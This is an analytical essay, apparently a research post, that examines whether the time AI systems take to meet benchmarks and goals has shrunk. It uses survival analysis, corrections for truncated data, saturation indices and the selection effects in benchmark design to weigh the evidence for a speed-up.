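Scores are scaled so that the first system gets −1 and people get 0. If the first system scored 40% on a benchmark and people score 90%, a later score of 65% becomes −0.5, and 95% becomes +0.1. Each curve starts in the year of the benchmark's release and crosses zero when a system beats the human score. Older curves take a long time to reach zero, and newer ones rise almost vertically.

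The original chart has only six curves. Two of them, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for transcribing telephone calls (Switchboard), begin in the 1990s and take roughly two decades to reach zero, so "decades" is based on two benchmarks. The other four are for ImageNet and three language benchmarks, GLUE and two versions of SQuAD, which have the steepest curves.

The rescaling also hides how far each goal was from the best existing result when it was set. The best program in the 1998 paper on MNIST misread about 0.7% of the digits, against an estimated 0.2% for people, a gap of half a percentage point. Matching people meant removing about 50 of the last 70 errors on a test of 10,000 images. On SQuAD, the first system scored 51% on a measure of word overlap and people scored 87%, a gap of 36 points. Both gaps have the same height on the chart. MNIST's slow climb partly reflects how hard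 it is to remove the last few errors, which researchers may not have found worth much effort.

When the team extended the chart in 2023, Contextual AI acknowledged that the later curves were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE. The team attributed this to much harder benchmarks, which developers had built in response to GLUE's quick saturation, and to testers scoring models with few or no worked examples instead of training them on the task first. So even on this chart, the speed-up hadn't continued through the early 2020s. HellaSwag was "basically solved", but BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, still lagged behind. The team also wrote that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, which is hard to reconcile with the eighteen months that Esposito and Zhang cite.

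Kiela and colleagues warned that systems above the human line at zero still failed on simple examples, and they did not claim that crossing it meant human-level ability with language. Some of the best models scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no higher than 50% on items that people had written specifically to fool such models.

### Counting thousands of benchmarks

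A count that doesn't start from famous goals avoids much of the selection by hindsight. Ott and colleagues made the largest such count, covering 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. They took the scores from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and tracked the record score on each benchmark over time.

Most benchmarks had too few results to follow. Only 1,935 of them, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. For the analysis of shapes, the researchers required at least five records over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks. Some had several measures of performance, so there were 1,079 curves. A clustering program sorted these by shape into three groups:

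| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 378 plateaus may not all be goals that systems met quickly. Ott and colleagues suggest that a plateau can occur because scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling, because researchers have run out of ideas, or because they have lost interest in the benchmark.

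Their method can't separate these causes, because it treats the last reported score as the maximum. They define the relative improvement at each step as

r = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A),

where R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} the one before it, A the first result on the benchmark and M the last. Before clustering the curves, they also stretched each one to run from 0 to 1, which has the same effect.

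Suppose people score 97% on two invented benchmarks. The records are 40, 50, 54 and 55% on the first and 40, 78, 93 and 97% on the second. Both series make two-thirds of their total gain by the second result and 93% by the third, so they look the same after rescaling. A forecaster would count both goals as met, although progress on the first stalled 42 points below the human score.

Ott and colleagues used the last score because nobody had worked out a realistic ceiling for most of the 3,765 benchmarks. Their measure is adequate for studying when records come in bursts, but it would badly overcount the goals met, and the curves alone aren't enough to work out by how much.

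Missing data add to the problem. The researchers estimated from a sample of 365 papers that Papers With Code had captured only about a third of record results. If the later records are missing, a curve that was still rising will look flat. Benchmarks with fewer than three results cause the opposite problem, because few people tried to meet the goal and it appears as neither met nor failed.

The count also provides little information about the years before 2012. The number of benchmarks in the data began to rise only in 2013, and the number with new results peaked in 2020. Ott and colleagues found quick plateaus especially common in the most recent years they covered, but their data end in mid-2021 and can't be used to test the claim that older goals took decades.

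### Newer benchmarks against older ones

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

The similar shares are some evidence that newer benchmarks saturate faster, since the older ones have had much more time. If the older group's average age is 80 months, its saturated share of 54.5% implies that a benchmark has a chance of about 1% a month of becoming saturated. At that rate, only 21% of benchmarks should be saturated at the age of two years. The observed share in the newer group is twice that, even though many of its benchmarks are less than two years old.

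The way the researchers chose benchmarks probably exaggerates the difference. Most benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports that large AI developers published between 2022 and 2025. A benchmark that systems saturated in 2018 and developers then dropped would rarely qualify. The old group therefore leaves out many of the benchmarks of its time that systems saturated fastest.

The measure of saturation also has a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the best models have similar scores below the ceiling. But like Ott and colleagues, they use the highest score so far as the ceiling. Their index runs from 0 to 1 and is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Five models that all score around 30% can therefore have a high index.

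The index also depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. Because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, the researchers replaced the number of items with its square root. On a test of 400 items, with the best model at 80% and the fifth at 75%, this gives an index of 0.87, which they class as high saturation, while using the full 400 would give about 0.06, which is low. When they used the full number across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore much less secure than the finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others.

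A fixed score threshold avoids counting stalled progress as success. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once a model scores 80%, so one stuck at 55% would be unmet. It finds that at least one family of models had passed 80% on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90% and finds that frontier scores on the major benchmarks passed it at different times between 2020 and 2025. Even the same threshold doesn't give comparable intervals, because 80% is close to the human score on VQA but about fifteen points below it on HellaSwag.

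## Why recent goals look fast while others are still unmet

Differences in how long ago goals were posed distort any comparison of old and new ones. A goal posed three years ago and already met cannot have taken more than three years, whereas one posed in 1976 could have taken up to fifty. Averaging only the met goals makes recent ones look quick, because the recent goals that will take a long time are still unmet and left out of the average.

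### Average intervals under a constant rate

This effect can make intervals seem to collapse even if nothing about AI progress has changed. Suppose that systems meet open goals at a constant rate r, so that the average wait over all goals is 1/r years. (With r = 0.1 the average is ten years, and the chance of meeting an open goal during a year is 9.5%.) After T years a share q = e^(−rT) of the goals is still open. These goals have already waited T years and will wait another 1/r on average, because the rate never changes. If M is the average interval of the goals that systems met within the T years, then

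1/r = (1 − q)M + q(T + 1/r),

and solving for M gives

M = 1/r − T/(e^(rT) − 1).

The table applies the formula to goals of different ages, all with r = 0.1.

| Years since posing | Share met so far | Average interval of the met goals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 9.7 years |
| 20 | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 63% | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 26% | 1.4 years |

Although every goal in the table had the same chance of being met each year, the average interval between posing and meeting a goal is 9.7 years for goals posed fifty years ago and 1.4 years for goals posed three years ago.

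For recent goals, the average interval is also a poor guide to the rate. If r were 0.01, goals posed three years ago and since met would have taken an average of 1.5 years, and if r were 0.5 they would have taken 1.1. A fiftyfold difference in the rate changes the average by only about four months because no interval can exceed three years. The share of goals met is far more informative, at 3% for the lower rate and 78% for the higher one.

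Epidemiologists faced the same problem in early 2020. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died within five. The later patients would seem to die faster even if the disease hadn't changed. Statisticians call such data right-truncated, meaning that the unfinished cases are missing from the sample.

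The error can be substantial. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the time from infection to symptoms from 65 early cases linked to Wuhan. The mean was 3.5 days without a correction for truncation and 4.7 days with one. A larger set of 162 cases, collected about three weeks later, had a mean of 4.8 days with the same correction.

Truncation is worse during exponential growth because a higher proportion of cases are recent, as *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out. The number of AI benchmarks has also grown quickly. If systems meet open goals at a constant rate r and the number of new goals grows at a rate g, the goals met in a given year have an average interval of 1/(r + g) instead of 1/r. With r = 0.1 per year and new goals doubling every two years (g = 0.35), the average settles at about 2.2 years instead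 of 10. Grouping goals by the year they were met therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

### Keeping unmet goals in the count

The remedy is to include unmet goals at their current age, which is the minimum time they will take. Statisticians call these cases right-censored and usually handle them with the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the share of goals still open at each age and plots it as a survival curve. A forecaster draws one curve for each cohort of goals posed in the same period and compares the curves at the same ages.

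The method multiplies conditional chances. In the example from *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a patient's chance of surviving three days in intensive care is the chance of surviving the first day, times the chance of surviving the second for those who reached it, times the chance of surviving the third for those who reached that. For AI goals, let n be the number still open and under observation just before a given age, and d the number that systems meet at that age. The share still open is then multiplied by 1 − d/n. A goal that is two years old and unmet counts in n at every age up to two years and then drops out. As *Survival Analysis Part I* notes, if no cases were censored, the method would reduce to simple division.

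In an invented example, an old cohort and a recent cohort each have ten goals. Systems met nine of the old goals after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16 and 20 years, and the tenth is still open after 30. They have met three of the recent goals, after 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 years, and the other seven have been open for 1, 1, 2, 2.5, 4, 5 and 6 years. Averaging only the met goals gives 8.3 years for the old cohort and 1.8 for the recent one, which looks like a speed-up of more than four times.

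| Age in years | Goals open just before | Goals met | Multiply by | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 58% |

Only seven goals remain at the second step because systems had met one and two others were just a year old. By this estimate, systems meet 10% of the recent goals within one year, 23% within two and 42% within five. The shares in the old cohort are 10%, 20% and 40%, so the apparent speed-up almost disappears. Dividing the three met goals by ten would give 30% within five years, which errs in the opposite direction because it counts a one-year-old goal as unmet after five years.

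The five-year estimate of 42% is rough, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points, because its last step is based on four goals. Recent cohorts always have this weakness, since few of their goals are old enough to provide evidence about long intervals.

The same calculation can be applied to the twenty goals compared earlier, from chess to the Erdős problems. Systems met an estimated 30% of the twelve goals posed after 2012 within one year, 60% within two and 80% within five. For the eight earlier goals, the shares are 0%, 13% and 38%. The difference remains after the correction, but only two of the twelve later goals are still open, so there was little to correct. Both lists consist mostly of goals that people remember because systems met them, and a survival curve can't account for unmet goals that nobody listed.

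Abandoned goals, such as the many benchmarks with hardly any results in the count by Ott and colleagues, are also hard to handle. Analysts usually count such a goal as open until the last attempt and then drop it. This works if people stop trying for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. If they give up on the hopeless tasks, the curve will overstate how fast systems meet goals.

### Fifty-two benchmarks that developers use

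*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, by İbrahim Ethem Deveci and Duygu Ataman, includes unmet goals in its count. It lists 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported results by August 2025. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, and none had on the other 25. Of those 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The two older ones, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test video understanding.

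Deveci and Ataman call this distribution striking and take it as a sign of rapid saturation. Inferring a rate from it requires the number of benchmarks released each year as well as the number unmet. Their appendix dates all 52 benchmarks, with 18 from 2025, 16 from 2024 and 18 from earlier years.

Half of the 2024 benchmarks were still unmet at the end of August 2025, when they were about 14 months old on average. That corresponds to about 5% of unmet benchmarks being met each month, or 45% each year. The last column of the table applies this rate to all the benchmarks, assuming releases were spread evenly over each year.

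| Released | Benchmarks | Unmet, August 2025 | Unmet at a constant 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 15 | 14.8 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 (used to set the rate) |
| 2015–2023 | 18 | 2 | 2.3 |

A constant rate reproduces the pattern almost exactly. Most unmet benchmarks are recent because models have had little time to meet them, which would be true at any constant rate. The count doesn't prove that the rate was constant, though, because it records only whether models had passed 80% by August 2025, not when. A rate that was low until 2022 and then jumped would also have cleared most of the old benchmarks by that date.

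The fit is also less impressive than it looks because the companies chose the benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to report it less often or drop it. They also looked at more than two hundred benchmarks used elsewhere but excluded them to keep the work manageable. The 45% a year is too low if the excluded benchmarks were mostly solved, and too high for benchmarks in general if many were obscure tests that nobody tried hard to pass.

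### Sixty benchmarks and the saturation index

The study by Akhtar and colleagues seems to point the other way. It found that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. If benchmarks saturated at a constant rate, the gap would be larger. If the younger group was a year old on average, 57.1% were not yet highly saturated after one year, so about 96% should be highly saturated after six (1 − 0.571⁶). Even if every benchmark in the younger group had been a full two years old, about 75% should be highly saturated at five years.

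Akhtar and colleagues report that the upward trend in saturation with age is not statistically significant. With sixty benchmarks split into three age groups of roughly twenty, the 11.6-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points, so the data can't show whether older benchmarks are more saturated. But they make it unlikely that all benchmarks saturate at the same constant rate, because the older group is so far below 96%.

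Recent benchmarks may appear to saturate faster than older ones more because of how the saturation index works than because of a real change in speed. The index is high whenever the five best models score about the same. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The uncertainty is 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92. Values of at least 0.7 count as high, and those of at least 0.9 as very high.

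MATH-500 really is close to solved. But LiveBench, a benchmark regularly updated to limit leaks, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79%. The top five models' scores are within 1.1 points of each other, and the uncertainty is about ten points. Akhtar and colleagues say this probably shows stagnation rather than saturation, and that the two are often hard to tell apart. Their presentation of the study gives ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a benchmark where stagnation ended after a change in how models work. If five models had scored between 1% and 5% on a hypothetical set of 100 puzzles before that change, the index would have been about 0.76, which counts as high.

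The index can also make a solved benchmark look unsolved. If the top five models had the same scores as on MATH-500, but on a test of 100,000 questions, the uncertainty would shrink to 0.9 points and the index would drop to 0.29, which counts as low, although the models would still get 98 or 99% of the questions right. In the regression by Akhtar and colleagues, age and the number of items were the two most consistent predictors of the index. If the older language benchmarks tend to be larger, as SQuAD with its 100,000 questions suggests, the index understates how many of them systems have solved.

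Whether BIG-Bench Hard counts as met depends on the measure. Akhtar and colleagues name it as a benchmark that remains unsaturated after long exposure, but in the count of 52, which used an 80% threshold, models had already passed it.

Selection probably lowers the older group's share as well, because benchmarks that developers dropped after models solved them rarely qualified for the study. Akhtar and colleagues also excluded benchmarks without a reasonably up-to-date leaderboard, which an abandoned benchmark is unlikely to have.

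To illustrate this effect, suppose that by 2022, systems have solved 80 of 100 benchmarks from 2018. Developers then keep reporting only ten of those 80, along with all 20 unsolved benchmarks, and systems solve half of the unsolved ones by 2025. A researcher looking at developers' reports would find 20 of 30 benchmarks solved, or 67%, while the true share is 90%.

Old benchmarks may also differ in difficulty. If 40% of each year's new benchmarks were easy and saturated within months, while the rest saturated at a rate of 5% a year, the saturated share would be 43% after one year and 56% after six. These figures are very close to the observed shares, even though the mix and the rates stay the same over time. The curve flattens because the easy benchmarks saturate early and mostly hard ones remain.

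The count of 52 suggests that the index accounts for a good part of the discrepancy. The benchmarks in that count also came from developers' reports, so they should be subject to similar selection, yet models had passed the threshold on 16 of the 18 that predate 2024, including five of the six dated 2019 or earlier. These numbers are small and the two lists only partly overlap, so recent benchmarks may still be saturating faster, but the similar shares in the two age groups are weak evidence for that.

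### What unfinished cases do to a trend

Even careful researchers can struggle to remove the effect of unfinished cases from a trend over time. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) studied how long scientists keep using large language models (LLMs) after their release. She measured the time from a model's release to the peak in the number of papers using it each year. The study followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, of which 22,504 had used a model to produce their results. The time to peak was 27% shorter with each later release year.

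She fitted a curve to each model's yearly counts and excluded models whose use had not yet peaked. The data end in 2025, so models released later had less time to reach a peak she could observe.

| Year of release | Years observed | Age at peak use | Peak as share of years observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 years | 57% |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 57% |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 years | 58% |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 years | 50% |
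| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 years | 50% |

In every year, the peak falls at or slightly past the middle of the period observed. If it always fell at the same fraction of that period, the time to peak would shorten by about 19% a year because the period itself shortens at that rate.

Trišović tested for this problem by keeping only models with a longer record. The yearly shortening fell from 27% to 23.5% when she required at least three years, and to 18% when she required four. She argues that an artefact would have fallen toward zero, whereas the estimate stayed large and statistically significant. But the remaining models have records of unequal length, with seven years for those from 2019 and only five for those from 2021. If every model peaked at a fixed fraction of its record, the time to peak would still shorten by about 15% a year, not far below her estimate of 18%.

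However, she excluded only three models as still rising, including only one of the 21 released in 2023. If scientists had taken up the 2023 models as slowly as the 2019 ones, most of the 21 should still have been rising. This is the best evidence that some of the shortening is real.

However, this evidence depends on a fitted curve, and a model from 2023 has only three yearly counts. Trišović fits a quadratic, which can pass exactly through any three points. If 20, 80 and 95 papers used a model in its first three years, the curve peaks at 2.3 years, within the observed period, so the model counts as past its peak although its use was still growing. The method can therefore record an unfinished case as a finished one with a short interval. She warns that the 2023 estimates need caution for this reason, and that excluding unfinished cases makes her lifespans lower bounds. The newest models'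 lifespans are probably underestimated the most, which would exaggerate the trend.

A fairer comparison would measure the share of each cohort's models that peaked within the same period after release, such as three years. Models from 2019 and 2023 would then both have three years of data, so any difference between them could not come from the length of the record.

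## How the choice of goals has changed

Comparing old and new cohorts at the same age deals with unfinished cases, but the cohorts may also have differed in difficulty from the day people posed them. If recent goals started out closer to the frontier, systems would meet them sooner without improving any faster. This selection argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A goal's interval equals its distance at posing (how far beyond the frontier it lay when someone set it) divided by the speed at which the frontier moves.
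2. In the early decades people posed far-off ambitions, such as beating the world chess champion, whereas recent designers build measuring instruments and set them just past the frontier.
3. So intervals would have shrunk even at constant speed.

If typical distances have fallen, short intervals can't prove that the speed changed, though it may have.

### Distance divided by speed

The division is close to a definition, as long as speed means the average speed over the interval. At 10 points a year, a goal 60 points beyond the frontier takes six years. (A goal that nobody works on stays open whatever its distance, so the formula applies only to goals that people pursue.)

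The formula also shows that shorter intervals alone don't establish whether goals were set closer to the frontier or the frontier moved faster. In the list of twenty goals, the median interval fell from ten years to about a year and a half, a factor of nearly seven. That fall could come from distances nearly seven times shorter, a frontier moving nearly seven times faster, or a combination, such as distances half as long and a frontier moving a little over three times faster.

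To choose between these accounts, we would need to know how far each goal was from existing capabilities when it was set, and benchmark scores don't show that. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes that Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, is harder than MMLU, but that it is difficult to tell by how much because nothing links the two scales. A score of zero is even less informative, since a model could score zero both on a goal that next month's model will meet and on one that will stay unmet for fifty years.

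Nor does the score at release predict how long a benchmark lasts.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Threshold | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 0% (language models) | 85% | 61 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 95% | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% | saturation | open after about 20 months |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 89.8% | 39 months |

The benchmark with the lowest starting score took the longest to meet, and the one with the second lowest took the least time. Four cases are too few for the order to mean much, but anyone who had used starting scores to judge how far off each goal was would have been badly wrong about two of them.

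### Were the old goals distant?

Early AI researchers treated chess as a stand-in for intelligence as a whole. No program of the 1950s came close to mastering it.

Yet the people who posed these goals didn't think of them as distant. Simon expected chess to take ten years. Other early goals were deliberately set near. Netflix asked for a 10% improvement on its existing software, and Fredkin's smaller prize required only the strength of an international master. Without the board games, the early and later goals in the list have similar yearly rates, as we would expect if both groups started at similar distances, though only three early goals then remain.

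A distant ambition can turn into a series of nearer goals, as it did with driverless cars. DARPA's desert race took 19 months to win. But *The AI Progress Paradox*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, reports that driverless cars still weren't ready for general use 16 years after DARPA's 2007 race in a mock city, although some had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Engineers couldn't learn about windblown rubbish until their cars could stay in lane, and the cars couldn't meet many fire crews until they could handle the rubbish. Each success exposed another failure, and fixing it became the next goal. A list of goals that includes the desert race but leaves out general use will therefore contain a short interval instead of what might have been a very long one.

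### How designers now set difficulty

Recent benchmark designers choose difficulty by looking at what current systems fail. *AutoBencher* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires a good benchmark to be difficult for existing models, so that there is room for later improvement. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to the small checks that programmers write before a feature works, which fail until the feature exists. His example was SWE-bench, the larger set from which OpenAI later selected SWE-bench Verified. The best system then scored 12.5% and the runner-up 3.8%.

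According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, considers a benchmark already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Press also recommends aiming for "-200%", an impossible score meaning that models should be able to improve threefold and still get nothing right.

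Taken literally, the two pieces of advice conflict, because models that start at 5% on a benchmark can already answer some of its questions. A designer can follow both only by mixing a few questions that models can answer with many that are far beyond them. The starting range then requires the easiest questions to be close to the frontier, but the time to saturation depends on the hardest ones, whose difficulty can't be inferred from the starting score.

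So the advice alone doesn't make recent goals near, but the format may. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes an old recipe for hard benchmarks, in which the tasks are text only, short, easy to grade, and ones on which human experts beat the models. The hardest question this recipe allows is one that an expert can answer fairly quickly. As systems approach that ceiling, even a designer who aims as high as the recipe allows sets a nearer goal each year. Suppose the ceiling is at 100 points and the best systems improve steadily from 40 to 90 over five years. At that rate, a benchmark set at the ceiling takes six years to meet if it is set at the start of the period and one year if it is set at the end.

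This is the strongest version of the selection argument because it doesn't assume that designers are lazy or want quick wins. It fits Greg Burnham's recollection on the Epoch AI podcast that making a benchmark on which scores started at zero used to be almost too easy and now takes some cleverness. It also explains why designers who drop one of the usual requirements still find distant goals. For example, the Erdős problems don't require that an expert already know the answer, and Astra solved only two of them.

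### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how designers set difficulty by filtering. It contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, with $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. The organisers tested each question on several leading models before accepting a submission, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question survived if the models on average did worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and two rounds of expert review cut these to the final set.

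Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam are "partially by design". The best model at release, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the questions without images, and others ranged from 2.7% to 8.5%. By September 2026 the best score was 61.4%.

When a benchmark keeps only questions that earlier models got wrong, some of the first gains on it require no improvement in the models. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a blog post by shash42, gives the extreme case, in which a designer tests one model, keeps the 30% of questions it got wrong, and announces a benchmark on which that model scores 0%. If models' mistakes are independent and each model gets 70% of the original questions right, the next model will score 70% on the new benchmark although it is no better than the first.

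Mistakes aren't independent, as shash42 says, because some questions are harder for every model. To allow for this, let p be the chance that a model of a given ability answers a particular question correctly. The question survives the filter with probability 1 − p, and the next model of the same ability answers it correctly with probability p. The expected score on the surviving questions is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, with both averages taken over all the original questions.

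In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, every model solves 60, no model solves 20, and each model has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. If a benchmark designer tests one model and keeps only the questions it fails, the 20 impossible questions and about ten of the even-chance ones remain. The tested model scores 0% on these 30 questions, but an equally good model solves about five of them, or 17%, so the score rises without any progress. If the designer instead keeps only the questions that five such models all fail, fewer than one even-chance question remains on average, and another equally good model scores about 1.5%.

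Humanity's Last Exam tested its questions on several models, which should have limited the automatic gain in scores that comes from keeping only questions models got wrong. Retries would have enlarged that gain. Contributors made over five attempts for every question that got through, and they presumably revised rejected questions and tried again, which gave the models another chance to get wrong something they could have solved. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores at release to this kind of noise and left the affected questions in. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

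Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a test of general knowledge about Taiwan, from the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check whether the questions were hard only for those seven, they selected questions using six models and tested a held-out model on them. If the models' mistakes were independent, the held-out model should have scored as well on the selected questions as on the full set. Instead, the held-out model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fell from 69.3% to 54.2%, slightly below the average of the six selecting models. A model from outside the group, with an average score on the full set, scored about one point above the group on the selected questions.

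Most of the difficulty therefore carried over to models that weren't used to select the questions. The filter in that test was mild, since one wrong answer was enough to keep a question. Chance would affect the selection more if a question were kept only when every model failed it. Even so, the automatic gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably several points, and most of it would already have been included in the scores at release, so it can't account for much of the rise from 13.4% to 61.4%.

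The filter also affects the interval because it removed every question that models could answer in late 2024. The easiest remaining questions were therefore just beyond what models could do, so scores could start rising with the next good model.

Huang and colleagues also filtered the Taiwanese benchmark's questions against models behind the frontier. The seven models they used, whose weights anyone can download, scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions, a range the team had aimed for. Within about six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard were above that range, and the best had 91.6%. The top three were Google's Gemini models, which the team had not used as filters. The leaderboard includes models released after the selection, but some of the apparent gain may come from models that were already stronger than the filters when the questions were selected.

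### Designers who tried to make goals last

Anyone making the selection argument has to explain why so many designers say they were aiming much further. Designers have good reason to aim far, because a benchmark stops being useful once it saturates. Wei notes in *Successful language model evals* that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE for this reason. GLUE's designers and Epoch both expected their benchmarks to last longer, and Phan and colleagues described theirs as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

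Suppose designers want a benchmark to last L years and expect the frontier to move at speed u, so they set the goal at a distance of L × u. If the frontier actually moves at speed v, the goal is met in L × u / v years, which is less than L only if v is greater than u. On this account, intervals shrank even though designers set more distant goals to offset the progress they expected, so progress would have sped up more than the intervals alone would imply.

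MirrorCode, which Epoch built with the research group METR, is a clear case of such a misjudgement. A system must write a program that behaves identically to an existing command-line program, given the documentation and a copy it can run, but not the code. Tom Adamczewski chose this design because it let him make the tasks almost arbitrarily hard, from ten-line utilities up to, in principle, the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. He meant the benchmark to be very difficult, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task they could definitely do was recreating a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI help. Programs of about 100,000 lines were still beyond them, though he suspected that a larger budget would change that.

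Construction time makes such misjudgements more likely. Designers fix the difficulty when they start work, but the interval starts at release, and the frontier keeps moving in between. If the goal starts D points beyond the frontier, the frontier moves v points a year, and the work takes b years, the interval is D/v − b years. With D at 20 points and half a year of work, the interval is a year and a half at a speed of 10 points a year, and six months at 20 points a year. Doubling the speed cuts the interval to a third, so the intervals shrink by more than progress speeds up. When D/v is less than b, systems can already meet the goal when it is released.

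The formula u/v assumes that designers know the distance to a goal and misjudge only the speed, but they may just as easily misjudge the distance. MirrorCode's tasks are specified exactly, so a system can compare its output with the original program as often as needed, and Adamczewski thinks this is why it can keep working for so long. Judging the tasks by how many weeks a person would need may have made them look further off than they were. Second Thoughts gives a similar example, arguing that almost anyone would once have said that a top mark in Advanced Placement biology took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 earned one with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. The surprise does not show that progress sped up in either case, because the goal may have been near all along.

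Some benchmarks have also lasted longer than their designers thought likely. Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Lee gave the leading score as 44.7%. The exam was not the last benchmark of its kind, and by January 2026 the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), no longer had "final" in its description.

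GPQA also held up, lasting about two years in all, whereas reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering, saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks as soon as they arrived. Burnham credits the effort that went into GPQA, with experts checking one another's questions to confirm that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist.

So the reply is right that designers didn't set out to pose easy goals, but their surprise is mixed evidence of a speed-up. The best evidence for one is that forecasting errors changed direction over a longer period. Simon expected a computer to become chess champion decades earlier than one did, whereas Epoch thought some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved for decades. If people had simply chosen nearer goals, and known it, we would expect their forecasts to have changed to match. Instead, the forecasts went from too optimistic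 to too pessimistic. But these are two famous misses, and a fair sample of forecasts might show a less clear pattern.

### Age, year and posing date

More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because of what demographers call the age-period-cohort problem. Three variables could affect a goal's yearly rate. The calendar year matters if AI as a whole is improving faster. The posing year matters if people have changed how they choose goals. The goal's age matters because, even at constant speed, the frontier gets closer to the goal every year. But a goal's age is always the calendar year minus the posing year, so any two of these determine the third.

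Suppose that each has a steady effect on the logarithm of the rate:

log rate = A × age + Y × year + P × posing year.

A goal's age is always the year minus its posing year, so we can add any number k to A and to P, subtract it from Y, and get exactly the same rate for every goal in every year. We therefore can't tell these versions apart, however much data we have.

| Goal posed in | Rate in 2020 | Rate in 2022 | Rate in 2024 | Rate in 2026 |
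|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| 2022 | | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| 2024 | | | 21% | 30% |

Two explanations, or any mixture of them, fit every number in the table. In the first, the choice of goals hasn't changed, and AI progress raises the rate at which each open goal is met by 20% every calendar year. In the second, each year's new goals start out 20% easier than the previous year's, and each goal then gets 20% easier every year as the frontier approaches it. An analyst can arrive at the first by assuming that a goal's age has no effect, or at the second by assuming that the calendar year has none, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption rather than the data.

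The ambiguity applies only to steady trends, not to a sudden change that affects goals of every posing date in the same calendar year. For example, if three goals posed in 2010, 2016 and 2022 all had a rate of 10% until 2023 and 30% from 2024, they would have been 14, 8 and 2 years old when the rate jumped, so no single effect of age could have caused it. A change in how people chose goals in 2024 couldn't have caused it either, because these goals were already open.

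When OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, systems passed the target scores on GPQA and ARC-AGI-1 within about four months of each other, though GPQA was ten months old and ARC-AGI-1 was five years old. Plain language models had made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 in the years before. The change in the models probably explains the timing, because the age of the goals and the way people were choosing goals at the time can't.

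Two goals that became famous partly because they were met in this way are weak evidence, however, and the jump didn't extend to every test. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that beat the experts on GPQA, scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam a few months later. Burnham describes three such jumps, each in a different sort of task: language exercises around the time of GPT-4, mathematics with the reasoning models, and software with recent coding agents.

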